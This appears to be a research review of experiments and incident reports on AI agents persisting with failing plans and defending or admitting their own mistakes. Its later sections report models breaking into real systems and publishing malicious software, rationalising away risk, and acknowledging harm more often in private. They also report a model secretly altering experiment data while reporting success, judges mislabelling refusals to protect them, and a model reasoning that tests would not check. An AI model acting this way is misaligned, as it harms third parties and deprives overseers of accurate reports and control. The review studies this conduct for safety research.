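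*Audit Without Verification* contains a milder version of this manipulation. Some agents read that they were individually responsible for reporting problems, and others read that all the companies shared the duty. Arslan measured how much more often agents raised an alarm about faulty goods than about sound ones. Individual responsibility increased this difference by 3.8 points for GPT-4.1 mini and 5.9 for Claude Haiku 4.5. But most of the GPT model's gain came from one especially emphatic wording, and the other two wordings made almost no difference.

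The liability notice concerns the agent's future conduct and does not change who made an earlier decision, so these results do not show that owning a past decision is harmless or beneficial. An agent that acts carefully because it will be held responsible for its next step may still hide a mistake it has already made.

The same penalty can encourage concealment. Suppose an agent that cares about penalties discovers that it has misdiagnosed a patient. It loses 10 points if it reports the error. Hiding the error carries a 30% chance of being caught and losing 20 points, an expected loss of only 6, so the agent does better by hiding it. If the rules instead forgive the error and deduct 10 points only for concealment, the agent loses nothing by reporting and an expected 3 points by hiding, so it should report. Whether liability makes an agent more honest depends on which acts it covers. The notice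 used by Wang and colleagues covers bad results as well as violations, unlike rules that judge human managers only on how carefully they decided.

Some of their dilemmas involve an earlier mistake. In a medical one, the agent finds its own diagnostic error, and disclosing it could lead to deactivation. But the published results on liability pool all the dilemmas, so they don't show whether the warning made the agent more or less willing to disclose that error.

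The effect of responsibility may also depend on who assigns it. In *A Push Down the Mountain*, Margolin (2026) cast Gemma 3 12B as a silver trader whose counterpart at another bank asks for help in manipulating the price. The agent traded in the requested direction in 5% of cases after a plain request, 25% when the counterpart mentioned a shared loss, and 33% when the counterpart added that it was up to the agent to prevent that loss. The last increase could be due to chance, but there was no sign of the restraint that followed the liability notice. This may be because a conspirator made the agent responsible for rescuing a trade, whereas an operator would make it responsible for obeying the rules.

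Margolin also tested a compromised past by inserting a real trader's old messages into the conversation as the agent's own. Longer histories had no detectable effect on whether the agent went along. With ten simulations per condition, the experiment could have missed a moderate effect, and it varied how much history the agent had rather than whose history it was. To separate the effect of owning a past error from the effect of future liability, an experimenter could present the medical error as either the agent's own or a predecessor's, and combine each version with liability for the original error, for concealment only, or for neither.

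## Experiments with agents that continue a failing task

An agent in the middle of a task reads its earlier steps and takes the next one, usually without being asked what it thinks of them. If it is too attached to a bad plan, that will show in what it does next.

Agents built on 2024 models often failed to switch to another approach when their first was blocked. In *Hell or High Water*, Wang, Hager and colleagues (2025) gave agents database questions and a library of 4,450 functions for answering them, then disabled the first function an agent used to attempt a solution. Another way to the answer always remained, but models such as GPT-4o and Gemini 2.0 Flash often failed to pursue it, even with far fewer functions to choose from. They may have been attached to their first plan or bad at finding a second one. The experiment can't separate these explanations, because every agent had chosen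 its own first function.

### Ten searches that lead nowhere

Xiao and Yu set the agent's history in advance. They generated 200 search tasks like the one about the Norwick Trials, each with fewer than 30 very short documents, and inserted zero, two, five or ten dead-end searches into the agent's turns. The agent had not run these searches, so they were its own only because they appeared in its turns.

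In the Norwick record, the first page of results lists the document that names the curator, right after the one about the organising committee. An agent that noticed this document could recover by searching for the curator by name.

Qwen3-Next, an open model from Alibaba, had by far the most trouble. With no history, it switched to the productive trail in all 200 tasks. After ten neutral searches it switched in 87%, and after ten dead-end searches in only 23.5%. The neutral history splits the drop into two parts:

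Total drop = 100 − 23.5 = 76.5 points

Drop from having a long history = 100 − 87 = 13 points

Drop from the dead end itself = 87 − 23.5 = 63.5 points

So a transcript's length did some harm by itself, but its content did most of the harm. Two dead-end searches were enough to cause a large drop.

The other eight models tested in all three conditions always switched after the neutral history. After the dead end, the switching rate fell by 17.4 percentage points for GLM-5, 15 for Claude Opus 5, and between 3.6 and 8 for five others. It did not change for MiniMax M2.5. Greater capability doesn't seem to protect against this drop, since the drop for Opus 5 was more than twice that for the much smaller Claude Haiku 4.5.

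Some of these agents may have given up instead of persisting, because an agent that reads the record and answers without another search counts as having stayed. The instruction to continue "from where you left off" may also influence agents more after a coherent series of searches than after ten unrelated ones.

### Changing only the label

To test ownership, Xiao and Yu condensed the dead-end searches into a list with one line per step and put it before the question. They presented the list as work "you have done" in one version and as the notes of "a previous assistant" in the other.

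None of the ten models showed a detectable difference in how often it switched when the earlier searches were presented as its own rather than someone else's. Qwen3-Next's estimate was in the opposite direction from self-justification, since it switched 8 percentage points less often when the searches were presented as someone else's. The 95% interval for that difference is 0.3 to 15.6 points, but the exact test gives p = 0.056 before correction for testing ten models.

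For eight models, the data rule out a difference of more than 5 points either way. That is less impressive than it sounds, because most of these models probably left the dead end almost every time. Xiao and Yu don't report the switching rates under the two labels, but the confidence intervals give some of them away. Claude Sonnet 4.6's difference was half a point, with an interval from −2.8 to +1.4. Their formula produces exactly that interval if the model switched in all 200 tasks under one label and in 199 under the other. The results for Claude Sonnet 5, Opus 5 and GPT-5.6 Sol fit models that switched every time under both. (Models that almost never switched would produce the same intervals, but these four switched at least 85% of the time even after the full dead-end history.)

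The "own" label could still have lowered the rate, so this isn't a strict ceiling. But an agent that finds a plan very easy to leave may leave it even if ownership makes it slightly more reluctant. The list was also a weak version of the dead end, because each line gave only a query and the code of one document it had found, without the pages of results that the agent saw in the main experiment.

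Qwen3-Next is more informative because the list did make it less likely to switch. Its difference and p-value imply that the two labels led to different outcomes in about 62 of the 200 tasks. In about 39 of them it switched only when the searches were its own, and in about 23 only when they were someone else's. Ownership could have made it more persistent, but there was no sign that it did. If the reversal is real, it may be because a user who passes on an assistant's notes seems to be recommending them.

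The test is therefore decent evidence that telling an agent it ran the earlier searches has no large effect on this kind of search. It provides little evidence about the effect of having run the searches or of seeing them in its own turns, because the agent never ran them and the list never appeared in its turns. Labels saying who wrote a code patch also had little effect on models' ratings in a fresh conversation, but ratings rose when a model's own patch appeared in its own turn. The missing experiment would keep the full searches in the agent's turns but tell the agent that a previous assistant had run them.

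### When the agents ran the searches themselves

In an exploratory part of the study, Xiao and Yu inserted nothing. They rigged the agent's first five searches to favor the dead-end trail, then let the search tool work normally. These searches belonged to the agent both by position and by actual authorship. The table compares switching after them with switching after ten inserted searches:

| Model | Switched after ten inserted searches | Switched after five of its own | Runs that reached a normal search |
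|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 93.3% | 48.7% | 76 of 196 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 92.5% | 79.1% | 43 of 200 |
| Claude Sonnet 5 | 92.0% | 77.6% | 125 of 200 |
| Claude Opus 5 | 85.0% | 85.4% | 199 of 200 |
| GPT-5.6 Luna | 96.4% | 81.2% | 117 of 200 |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 95.0% | 85.5% | 117 of 200 |
| Qwen3-Next | 23.5% | 96.0% | 25 of 200 |
| GLM-5 | 82.6% | 79.2% | 48 of 197 |
| MiniMax M2.5 | 100% | 99.4% | 166 of 200 |

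Seven of the nine models switched less often after running their own searches than after being given an inserted history with twice as many searches, though the difference was very small for MiniMax M2.5. We would expect this if doing the work made an agent more attached to it. But agents that ran their own searches had already used at least five of their twelve calls, so they had less chance to find the right trail than agents with an inserted history, which still had all twelve.

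The second column of percentages also leaves out every run that ended before the search tool began to work normally. Qwen3-Next's 96% therefore comes from only 25 of its 200 runs. In the other 175, it may have accepted a wrong answer from the dead-end trail, so the 96% may overstate its flexibility. Opus 5 almost always kept searching, so its two rates are nearly the same. A fair comparison would give another agent an exact copy of each run after the fifth search, with the same number of calls left.

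### Copying a step that has just failed

An agent can repeat a mistake without defending it, because language models tend to repeat text they have just read. *Feedback That Backfires* (Gumaan, 2026) measured this tendency in six small models with 135 million to 1.7 billion parameters.

Each of six models saw a task in which a tool call had failed, for example because it left out a required argument. Gumaan compared how likely the model was to write the same call before and after the transcript recorded the failure. All six became more likely to repeat the call, although a model that learns from an error message should become less likely to do so. In a choice among the failed call, the correct call and two other wrong ones, the average probability of the failed call rose from 6% to 54%.

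To find out why, Gumaan replaced the error message with a neutral acknowledgement that the call had been recorded. The increase then splits into two parts:

Total increase = increase from seeing the call + increase from learning that it failed

For the smallest model, the log-probability of the failed call rose by 23.92. Having the call in the transcript added 21.69, and the error message added 2.23. (An increase of 1 makes the call about 2.7 times as likely.) Across the six models, having the call in the transcript accounted for 83% of the increase. The error message made repetition slightly more likely, perhaps because it repeated the tool name and the argument. In a second test, with faulty Python programs, error messages made repetition slightly less likely, but having the program in the transcript had a much larger effect in the opposite direction.

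Gumaan created all of these mistakes by altering correct calls, rather than using the models' own mistakes, so that every model would face the same ones. Gumaan never attributed the failed call to someone else, but if the cause is copying, models should repeat another agent's failed call nearly as often as their own.

Copying may also help explain why ten searches strongly held back Qwen3-Next, while a sentence about money already spent had no effect on gpt-oss-120B in the business cases Bose tested. The sentence gives a model no sequence of steps to continue. But the two models may also just differ.

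### Editing the transcript

If the failed call itself causes the problem, a better error message won't help much. In Gumaan's tests, adding a hint about the correct argument made no detectable difference, but replacing the call with a short description of the failure (for example, that creating an event failed because an argument was badly formatted) removed 76% of the effect. The software can generate this description from its own error codes, without another model.

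Gumaan then let one model, Qwen2.5-0.5B, work freely on 24 office tasks with up to six steps each:

| What happens after a failed call | Tasks solved | Failed calls that exactly repeat an earlier one | Runs that end in a loop |
|---|---|---|---|
| The transcript keeps the call and the error message | 42% | 31% | 29% |
| The same, with an instruction not to repeat failed calls | 58% | 24% | 17% |
| A description replaces the call | 33% | 16% | 8% |
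| The transcript keeps the call, but the software blocks exact repeats | 42% | 8% | 12% |
| The software deletes the failed step | 33% | 80% | 67% |

Deleting the failed attempt from the transcript was the worst option. The model always chose its most likely next token, so it usually repeated the mistake when the software restored the earlier transcript. More random sampling might have led to a different attempt. An agent's context needs to record that an attempt failed, preferably without including the full attempt.

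Neither the description nor the block helped the model solve more tasks. The instruction did, though it didn't detectably reduce repetition, and Gumaan offers no firm explanation. Because the experiment used only 24 tasks and a very small model, its results show how to stop an agent from looping but not how to make it succeed. They also may not apply to much larger models. Within each family Gumaan tested, the larger model copied less, but his estimate of the size at which the effect would vanish ranged from 20 billion to 79 billion parameters, depending on which model he left out of the calculation.

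### When errors lead to more errors

Earlier mistakes in a transcript can also make a model more likely to make new ones. In *The Illusion of Diminishing Returns*, Sinha, Arun and colleagues (2025) gave models a dictionary that assigned a number to each word, then had them keep a running total as new words arrived. They rewrote the models' earlier answers to contain a chosen share of errors and measured accuracy at turn 100. They scored only the latest addition, so a model that added correctly to a wrong total still got credit.

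Accuracy fell as the share of errors rose. Models with more than 200 billion parameters, including DeepSeek-V3 and Kimi K2, were almost perfect at turn 100 after a correct history, but they also did worse after a history with errors. The histories were equally long, so length can't explain the difference. Sinha and colleagues suggest that a model trained to predict the next token continues a record of poor answers with another poor answer.

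Larger models were no less vulnerable to earlier wrong answers, but Qwen3 models in thinking mode, which reason at length before they answer, were just as accurate when every earlier answer was wrong. Their reasoning didn't refer back to those answers. For models without this mode, removing the earlier turns helped, while telling them to check their work helped only partly.

The effect probably depends on how demanding each step is. *Context Injection and Long-Horizon Reliability* (2026) tested the same range of Qwen3 models and found that they could maintain a simple counter in conditions where they had failed to maintain a running total. Adding one is easier than looking up a number and adding it to a total.

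A model that makes a new mistake at turn 100 isn't defending the one at turn 99, though from the outside, work that keeps getting worse can look very much like a refusal to admit a mistake. Reasoning could also explain part of the difference between agents in the Norwick task. Xiao and Yu used the Instruct version of Qwen3-Next, which has no thinking mode, and it was the most persistent model in pursuing the dead end.

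### Taking over another agent's work

If an agent persists because of what it reads, another agent's transcript should hold it back too. Ganz, Shpigel Nacson and colleagues (2026), in *The Handoff Tax*, tested this on 500 coding tasks by switching models partway through. The new model always received the files as the first model had left them. In some runs it also received the complete transcript, and in others it received no transcript at all. These are the shares of tasks solved:

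| Handover | With the full transcript | Without the transcript | New model working alone from the start |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Haiku 4.5 to Opus 4.7 | 69.2% | 72.4% | 79.2% |
| GPT-5.6 Luna to Sol | 67.5% | 79.7% | 83.7% |
| Claude Opus 4.7 to Haiku 4.5 | 65.6% | 60.9% | 54.6% |
| GPT-5.6 Sol to Luna | 81.0% | 75.4% | 63.6% |

The stronger models did better without the weaker models' transcripts, especially in the GPT pair. The stronger models had written none of those steps, so actual authorship can't explain why the transcripts hurt them. The weaker models benefited from reading the stronger models' transcripts. A transcript pulls the next agent toward the approach it records, so whether it helps or hurts depends on how good that approach is.

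In the Claude results, the average task cost $1.61 when Opus continued Haiku's work with the full transcript. Discarding that work and starting again with Opus cost $0.90, including the cost of Haiku's attempt, and solved 10 percentage points more tasks.

Ganz and colleagues passed the transcript on verbatim, so the earlier steps presumably appeared where the new model's own turns would be. They didn't have the new model take over an equally bad attempt of its own, so their experiment doesn't isolate the effect of authorship. *AgentBaton* (2026) comes closer to testing whether the position of the history matters. When a stronger model took over from a weaker one, it did better with the history in a log file than in its conversation. But a model can decide how much of a log file to read, so the benefit may come from reading less of the history.

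One remedy for escalation in people is to put someone new in charge. *Agents Cannot Hand Over What They Have Not Yet Understood* (2026) suggests that replacing an AI agent won't change much if the new agent reads everything the old one read. The experiment compared an agent that played eight lives in a simulated world, keeping its whole history, with a chain of eight agents that played one life each. When each new agent got the complete record, the chain did as well as the single agent. When each got only a 300-character note, the chain lost between 19% and 48% of the models' gains from their history.

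This makes sense for a model that has no memory outside its transcript, because a fresh copy that reads the full record is in almost the same position as the agent that produced it. The experiment measured learning, not attachment to a bad plan, but a developer who replaces a stuck agent should probably also change what the replacement reads. However, replacing the full record with a short note can leave out useful lessons along with the bad plan.

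### A trader's messages as the agent's own

In the silver-trading simulations described earlier, Margolin recorded what the agent said as well as how it traded. These are the results for different numbers of the real trader's messages, from a working manuscript last updated in November 2026:

| Trader's messages shown as the agent's own | Traded as the other bank asked | Agreed in words on days without trading |
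|---|---|---|
| None | 12% | 15% |
| 1 | 10% | 13% |
| 15 | 17% | 39% |
| 45 | 12% | 36% |

The longer histories more than doubled how often the agent agreed in words, but its trades showed no detectable trend. A second run with the other bank's original messages also showed no effect on trades, with rates of 8%, 10% and 7%. Copying fits this pattern fairly well, because the inserted history contained chat messages showing how to answer a conspirator, but no trades.

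In a separate analysis, Margolin rewrote the agent's own chat replies from earlier simulations and measured the probability that its next order would match what the other bank wanted. Replacing each refusal with a cooperative reply from another simulation raised this probability by 3.5 percentage points, and replacing every reply with a scripted agreement raised it by 14.6 points. Margolin concludes that a record of cooperation influences the agent when written in the agent's own voice, but not in a human trader's.

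The comparison doesn't really support that conclusion. The scripted replies had the largest effect, and the agent hadn't written those either. The two tests also differ in that the rewritten conversations included a second bank that encouraged the scheme, and their analysis measured probabilities, while the first test counted actual trades. To isolate the effect of voice, a test would have to present the same agreements once in the trader's words and once in Gemma's, in otherwise identical conversations.

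A small run with another model, Ministral 3 14B, consisted of five simulations with identical neutral messages. The model never traded as asked in three of them, but did so on 83% and 50% of requests in the other two. The simulations differed at the start only in random sampling, so a real choice the model made early on may have influenced later ones through the transcript, though five simulations are only weak evidence of this.

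### Staying with a chosen goal

In most of these experiments, someone other than the agent wrote its history. Molinaro, August and colleagues (2026), in *Language Model Goal Selection Differs from Humans' in a Self-Directed Learning Task*, also tested models that chose their own goals, using a fishing game from earlier research on people. The player fills a net with crabs, octopuses or fish, and each full net earns a point. Every round offers a different amount of each animal. The player can switch animals at any time, but switching empties the net.

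Suppose a net holds 33 animals and already contains 20 crabs. If each round now offers 2 crabs or 9 octopuses, filling the net with crabs takes seven more rounds, while starting again with octopuses takes four. The player should give up the crabs unless the offers are likely to change soon.

The researchers calculated how much better switching had to be before a player was as likely to switch as to stay. A perfect player would score 0, and a positive score means the player stays too long.

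| Player | Average score | Nets filled |
|---|---|---|
| People | 3.17 | 38.6 |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 2.49 | 39.0 |
| Qwen3 32B | 2.67 | 34.1 |
| GPT-5 | 4.55 | 36.7 |
| Centaur | −1.68 | 20.1 |

Gemini and Qwen stayed too long by about as much as people did, and GPT-5 stayed even longer. Centaur, a model trained on psychology experiments to predict human behavior, switched too readily. Claude Sonnet 4.5 switched animals too rarely to have a meaningful score. It switched once in each of 10 games and never in the other 30. Qwen played differently from people despite its similar score, because it was worse at picking the best alternative when it switched.

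The models had chosen their animals themselves, and the prompt listed each earlier round as their own choice, so the game combines making a decision with being told that one made it. But no model took over a partly filled net from another player. The models might have stayed just as long with a predecessor's crabs, because they misjudged the value of switching or because a long list of crab choices made another one more likely.

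Claude's behavior in a different game makes the second possibility more plausible. Molinaro and colleagues had models choose which of several recipes to work on. In a version with invented words, Claude chose the same recipe as in the previous round 94% of the time, though it got only 17% of its attempts right. A model that repeats itself this often may have no special attachment to the choices it made.

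## Reports of agents defending or admitting their own mistakes in use

Developers and outside testers have published some of the answers models gave when confronted with something they had done. In these cases, models sometimes defended their mistakes and sometimes admitted them. The cases can't show how often models do either, because a brazen excuse is more likely to be publicized than an apology and a quick fix.

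An early example comes from the research lab Transluce, which tested a pre-release version of OpenAI's reasoning model o3 and published its findings in April 2025. The model had no tool for running code, but it often claimed to have run some. In one conversation, a user asked for a large prime number, and o3 claimed to have found one with a program. When the user pointed out that the number wasn't prime, o3 blamed a mistake in copying the result, even though it had never run a program.

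o3 may not have known that its explanation was false. The software removes a model's reasoning from earlier turns, so o3 could see its claim about the program but not how it had arrived at the number. Transluce suggested this as a possible cause. A model that has to explain an answer without seeing where it came from may invent a plausible history, and a copying mistake would be plausible if the earlier claim were true.

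Halstead and Westover describe a case that ignorance explains less well. They asked o3-mini, a smaller OpenAI model, to factor 6,340,427, which is 1,861 × 3,407. The summary of its reasoning showed that it had noticed itself skipping steps against instructions, yet it assured the user that it had skipped none. They picked this example because it was so blatant, but the model often gave the same assurance while failing to find any factors. Evidence this clear is unusual. AI Digest's *What Do We Tell the Humans?* reports that models rarely state an intention to lie, and more often make false statements that happen to suit them.

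### Questioning Claude about real intrusions

The most detailed records come from Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* (2026). Several Claude models were doing security exercises that required retrieving a hidden piece of data from a fictional company. According to their prompts, they had no internet access, but a configuration error had left them connected, and they broke into real systems. In the most serious case, Claude Mythos 5 published a malicious software package that 15 outside computers installed.

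The researchers later cut the transcripts off at various points, added a question from a human and recorded the model's reply. The model had taken all the earlier steps itself, and they appeared in its own turns, so it owned them by both authorship and position.

Mythos 5 usually answered that it was in a simulation. Sometimes it conceded a small chance of real harm, and the researchers then asked why it was continuing. In 56% of these cases, it withdrew the concession and insisted there was no risk. It stopped or scaled down its actions in only 7%. In one exchange, it put the chance that its target was real at 5%, then dismissed that figure as a lazy hedge and lowered it to 2% at most.

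Mythos 5 had learned nothing new about the target between the two answers, so evidence can't explain the change. A model that admits a risk and is asked why it is continuing can either stop or play down the risk. Mythos 5 still had data to retrieve, so it may have played down the risk to finish the task, or it may have been defending its earlier actions.

Anthropic's search of Mythos 5's training runs fits this second reading. A classifier flagged roughly 2% to 3% of training episodes as ones where the model recognized a rule and argued its way around it. In 42.1% of the flagged episodes, the model reasoned that the tests wouldn't check. In 10.5%, it explained away a failure, for example by dismissing a failed test as unrelated to its work. In only 0.1%, it noticed that it had already broken a rule and then justified doing so. But nobody in these episodes asked the model to account for itself,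 which is when we would most expect it to defend its actions.

The replies also changed over the course of the incident. Shortly after Mythos 5 committed itself to publishing the package, about 88% of its answers acknowledged possible effects on real systems. By action 250 the figure was about 15%, and it was close to zero when the model published the package, around action 1,400. The software twice replaced the long transcript with a summary. Acknowledgment fell after the first summary and rose to about 40% after the second. So although the overall decline looks like growing attachment to a plan, what the model could read about its past seems to have mattered at least as much as how long it had been committed.

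Mythos 5's answers may also have depended on who it expected to read them. It acknowledged possible harm in 27% of replies when the question was described as a private note that the operators wouldn't read, compared with 13% otherwise. Concern for reputation could explain this difference, but the promise of privacy may also have hinted that the questioner expected a confession. The model was only slightly less likely to acknowledge harm just after a dangerous action (13%) than after other actions (17%), which is weak evidence that it was rationalizing what it had just done.

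Mythos 5 also attacked a real software project during a test by the UK AI Security Institute. Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of the UK AISI cybertesting incident* (2026) reports that the model took unsanctioned actions in nine of the 43 runs. In *Alignment Investigation of Mythos 5's Behaviour* (2026), Järviniemi, Souly and colleagues reran the decisive moment in a simulation and asked the model about the project's maintainer. It often gave invalid reasons for believing that the maintainer wasn't a real person. For example, it inferred that the maintainer was an AI because the project contained instructions for an AI coding assistant, although human programmers often use such assistants. All the clearly invalid reasons that the researchers found favoured the conclusion that allowed the attack.

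These questions came just before the model submitted its malicious code, so its answers defended a plan more than a past act. The answers were also a poor guide to its behavior. As Järviniemi and colleagues added more evidence that the maintainer was real, Mythos 5 more often said that an attack would harm a real person, but it attacked just as often.

### Admissions and what prompted them

Claude Opus 4.7 made a different mistake in the incidents that Anthropic investigated. It recognized that it had reached a real company, but assumed that the company was part of the exercise because its name nearly matched the fictional target's. When the researchers asked whether it was authorized to access the system, it said yes 75% of the time. When they then asked who had authorized it and whether the authorization covered a real company's live system, it conceded every time that it did not have permission.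 In one reply, it listed things it shouldn't have done, including a step that had probably deleted a user's record.

An unreleased research model was just as ready to admit a mistake. It had tested whether the internet was real and wrongly concluded that it was in a simulation. The researchers told it that it had accepted the evidence for a simulation and explained away the evidence against one, and asked whether this was biased. It conceded at least some bias in every reply and conceded it fully in 60% of them. In 28%, it also changed its conclusion.

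However, both models were answering leading questions. GPT-4o abandoned most of its answers about latitude when an adviser disagreed, and a model like that might also admit to any fault a questioner suggests. To tell recognition from agreement, the researchers would need to accuse the models of some mistakes they hadn't made. If a model confessed to those too, its confessions wouldn't be evidence that it recognized its real mistakes.

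Stating a principle didn't necessarily change what the research model did. In 225 of 300 replies, it said it would not proceed against a target if it knew the target was real. In 210 of those, it continued the task anyway, usually arguing that the target was simulated or narrowing what it planned to do.

One admission by Gemini 3.1 Pro is easier to check. In *Agentic Misalignment in Summer 2026*, Lynch, Hughes and colleagues (2026) placed it in a simulated AI laboratory. Gemini objected to an experiment, secretly altered the data so that the experiment would have no effect, and reported that the run had succeeded. When the project lead asked whether the run had used the approved data and whether the report had left anything out, Gemini admitted the change. It later wrote, "I actively hid my actions to avoid detection," and added that it had disclosed this only because the questions left it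 no room to lie by omission.

This explanation matches Gemini's earlier reasoning, in which it decided to act subtly because canceling the job would alert the team. So it wasn't simply inventing a motive to satisfy its questioner. But it was admitting to deliberate disobedience rather than to a decision that had turned out badly. The researchers also chose this transcript as the clearest of many. Gemini interfered secretly in 11 of 20 runs of the scenario and openly in eight.

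Opus 4.7 and Gemini both conceded when asked about particular facts, such as who gave permission or which data the run had used. Mythos 5 backed away from its admissions when the researchers asked why it was continuing, a question that invites an argument. The models and situations differ too much to show that the wording caused the difference, but a developer who wants an accurate account from an agent would probably do well to ask first for facts that the logs can confirm.

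### Whether the models were defending their own acts

None of these reports tests a model's response to the same mistake both as its own and as someone else's. Anthropic came closest by giving transcripts of three incidents to nine Claude models. When asked about bias right after a key step in the Mythos 5 transcript, Mythos 5 admitted it about 23% of the time, while Opus 5 and Mythos 5.1 nearly always did. Ownership could explain the difference, since only Mythos 5 had written the transcript. But Mythos 5 also admitted bias only about 37% of the time when asked about the research model's transcript, so it seems reluctant to admit bias in general.

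The models' next actions are more suggestive. In each of the three transcripts, the model that had originally acted was among the least likely to hold back at the decisive moment. In their own transcripts, Mythos 5 held back about 23% of the time, Opus 4.7 about 17% of the time, and the research model almost never.

However, Anthropic was studying these transcripts because those models had gone ahead. Suppose that all nine models are equally reckless overall, but in different situations. A transcript in which Opus 4.7 does harm will then usually involve a situation where Opus 4.7 is especially reckless, so the other models will look more careful in it. Each model would therefore tend to look worse than the others on its own incident, even if authorship had no effect. The comparison also doesn't test stated ownership, because nobody told the other models that they were reading someone else's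 work.

Anthropic also found that Mythos 5's own recent activity could weaken an instruction. The researchers inserted a reminder to leave alone any system the task didn't name. When the reminder came immediately before the model's next step, the model stopped 90% of the time. It stopped 55% of the time with one of its own turns in between, and 40% with three. The researchers suspect that a kind of momentum contributed to the model's biased reading of the evidence. The decline could also come from copying, as when small models repeated failed tool calls, or from the greater distance from the instruction. Putting another agent's turns in between would show whether the activity has to be the model's own.

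An experiment by Lynch and colleagues suggests that models sometimes protect a kind of behavior no matter who did it. Claude models had to label transcripts in which Claude Sonnet 4.6 had refused an operator's instructions on ethical grounds. The correct label was "non-compliant", but the prompt warned that transcripts with this label would be used to discourage such behavior in future models. Claude Mythos Preview gave the wrong label 85.6% of the time. When the prompt said instead that the "compliant" label would discourage the behavior, its error rate fell to 16.7%.

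Sonnet 4.6 was the only judge that had produced the refusals, so its error rate should have stood out if the judges had been defending their own conduct. Its rate was 82.2%, about the same as those of Mythos Preview and Opus 4.7 (83.3%). But the judges presumably saw nothing wrong with the refusals, so they might treat a real mistake differently.

### Teaching models to own up

Owning a mistake can also mean admitting it and taking responsibility for it. In its constitution, the document that sets out how it wants Claude to behave, Anthropic asks Claude to care about the consequences of its mistakes, take ownership of them and learn from them, but without excessive anxiety or self-punishment. The caution against anxiety and self-punishment is sensible, because a model that finds its own mistakes intolerable has more reason to deny them. Anthropic also asks Claude to behave the same way whether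 or not it thinks anyone is observing it, and Mythos 5 fell short of this when it acknowledged harm twice as often in private.

OpenAI has tried to train models to admit their failings. Manas Joglekar and colleagues described the method in December 2025 in *Training LLMs for Honesty via Confessions*. After the model answers, it is asked for a separate report, the confession, on whether it followed the letter and spirit of its instructions. A judge rewards the confession only for honesty, and nothing in it affects the reward for the original answer. A model that cheated on a test can therefore keep whatever reward the cheating earned and gain more by admitting it. Confession training removes the disincentive that led the agent in the earlier example to hide its misdiagnosis of a patient.

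Joglekar and colleagues trained a version of GPT-5 Thinking in this way and tested it in situations designed to provoke bad behavior, such as inventing facts or exploiting flaws in a grading system. On average, it misbehaved and then failed to confess in 4.4% of cases. This is a share of all cases, so it doesn't show how often the model confessed after misbehaving. If it misbehaved in 20% of cases, for instance, it would have hidden or missed 22% of its violations. Training improved the honesty of its confessions only modestly, because the model often confessed without it.

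The method gives a model a reason to report the faults it has detected, but it can't make the model detect the others. The experiments on code review showed that a model may rate its own broken patch too highly when the patch appears in its own turn. If it judges that the patch works, even an honest confession will leave out the bug.
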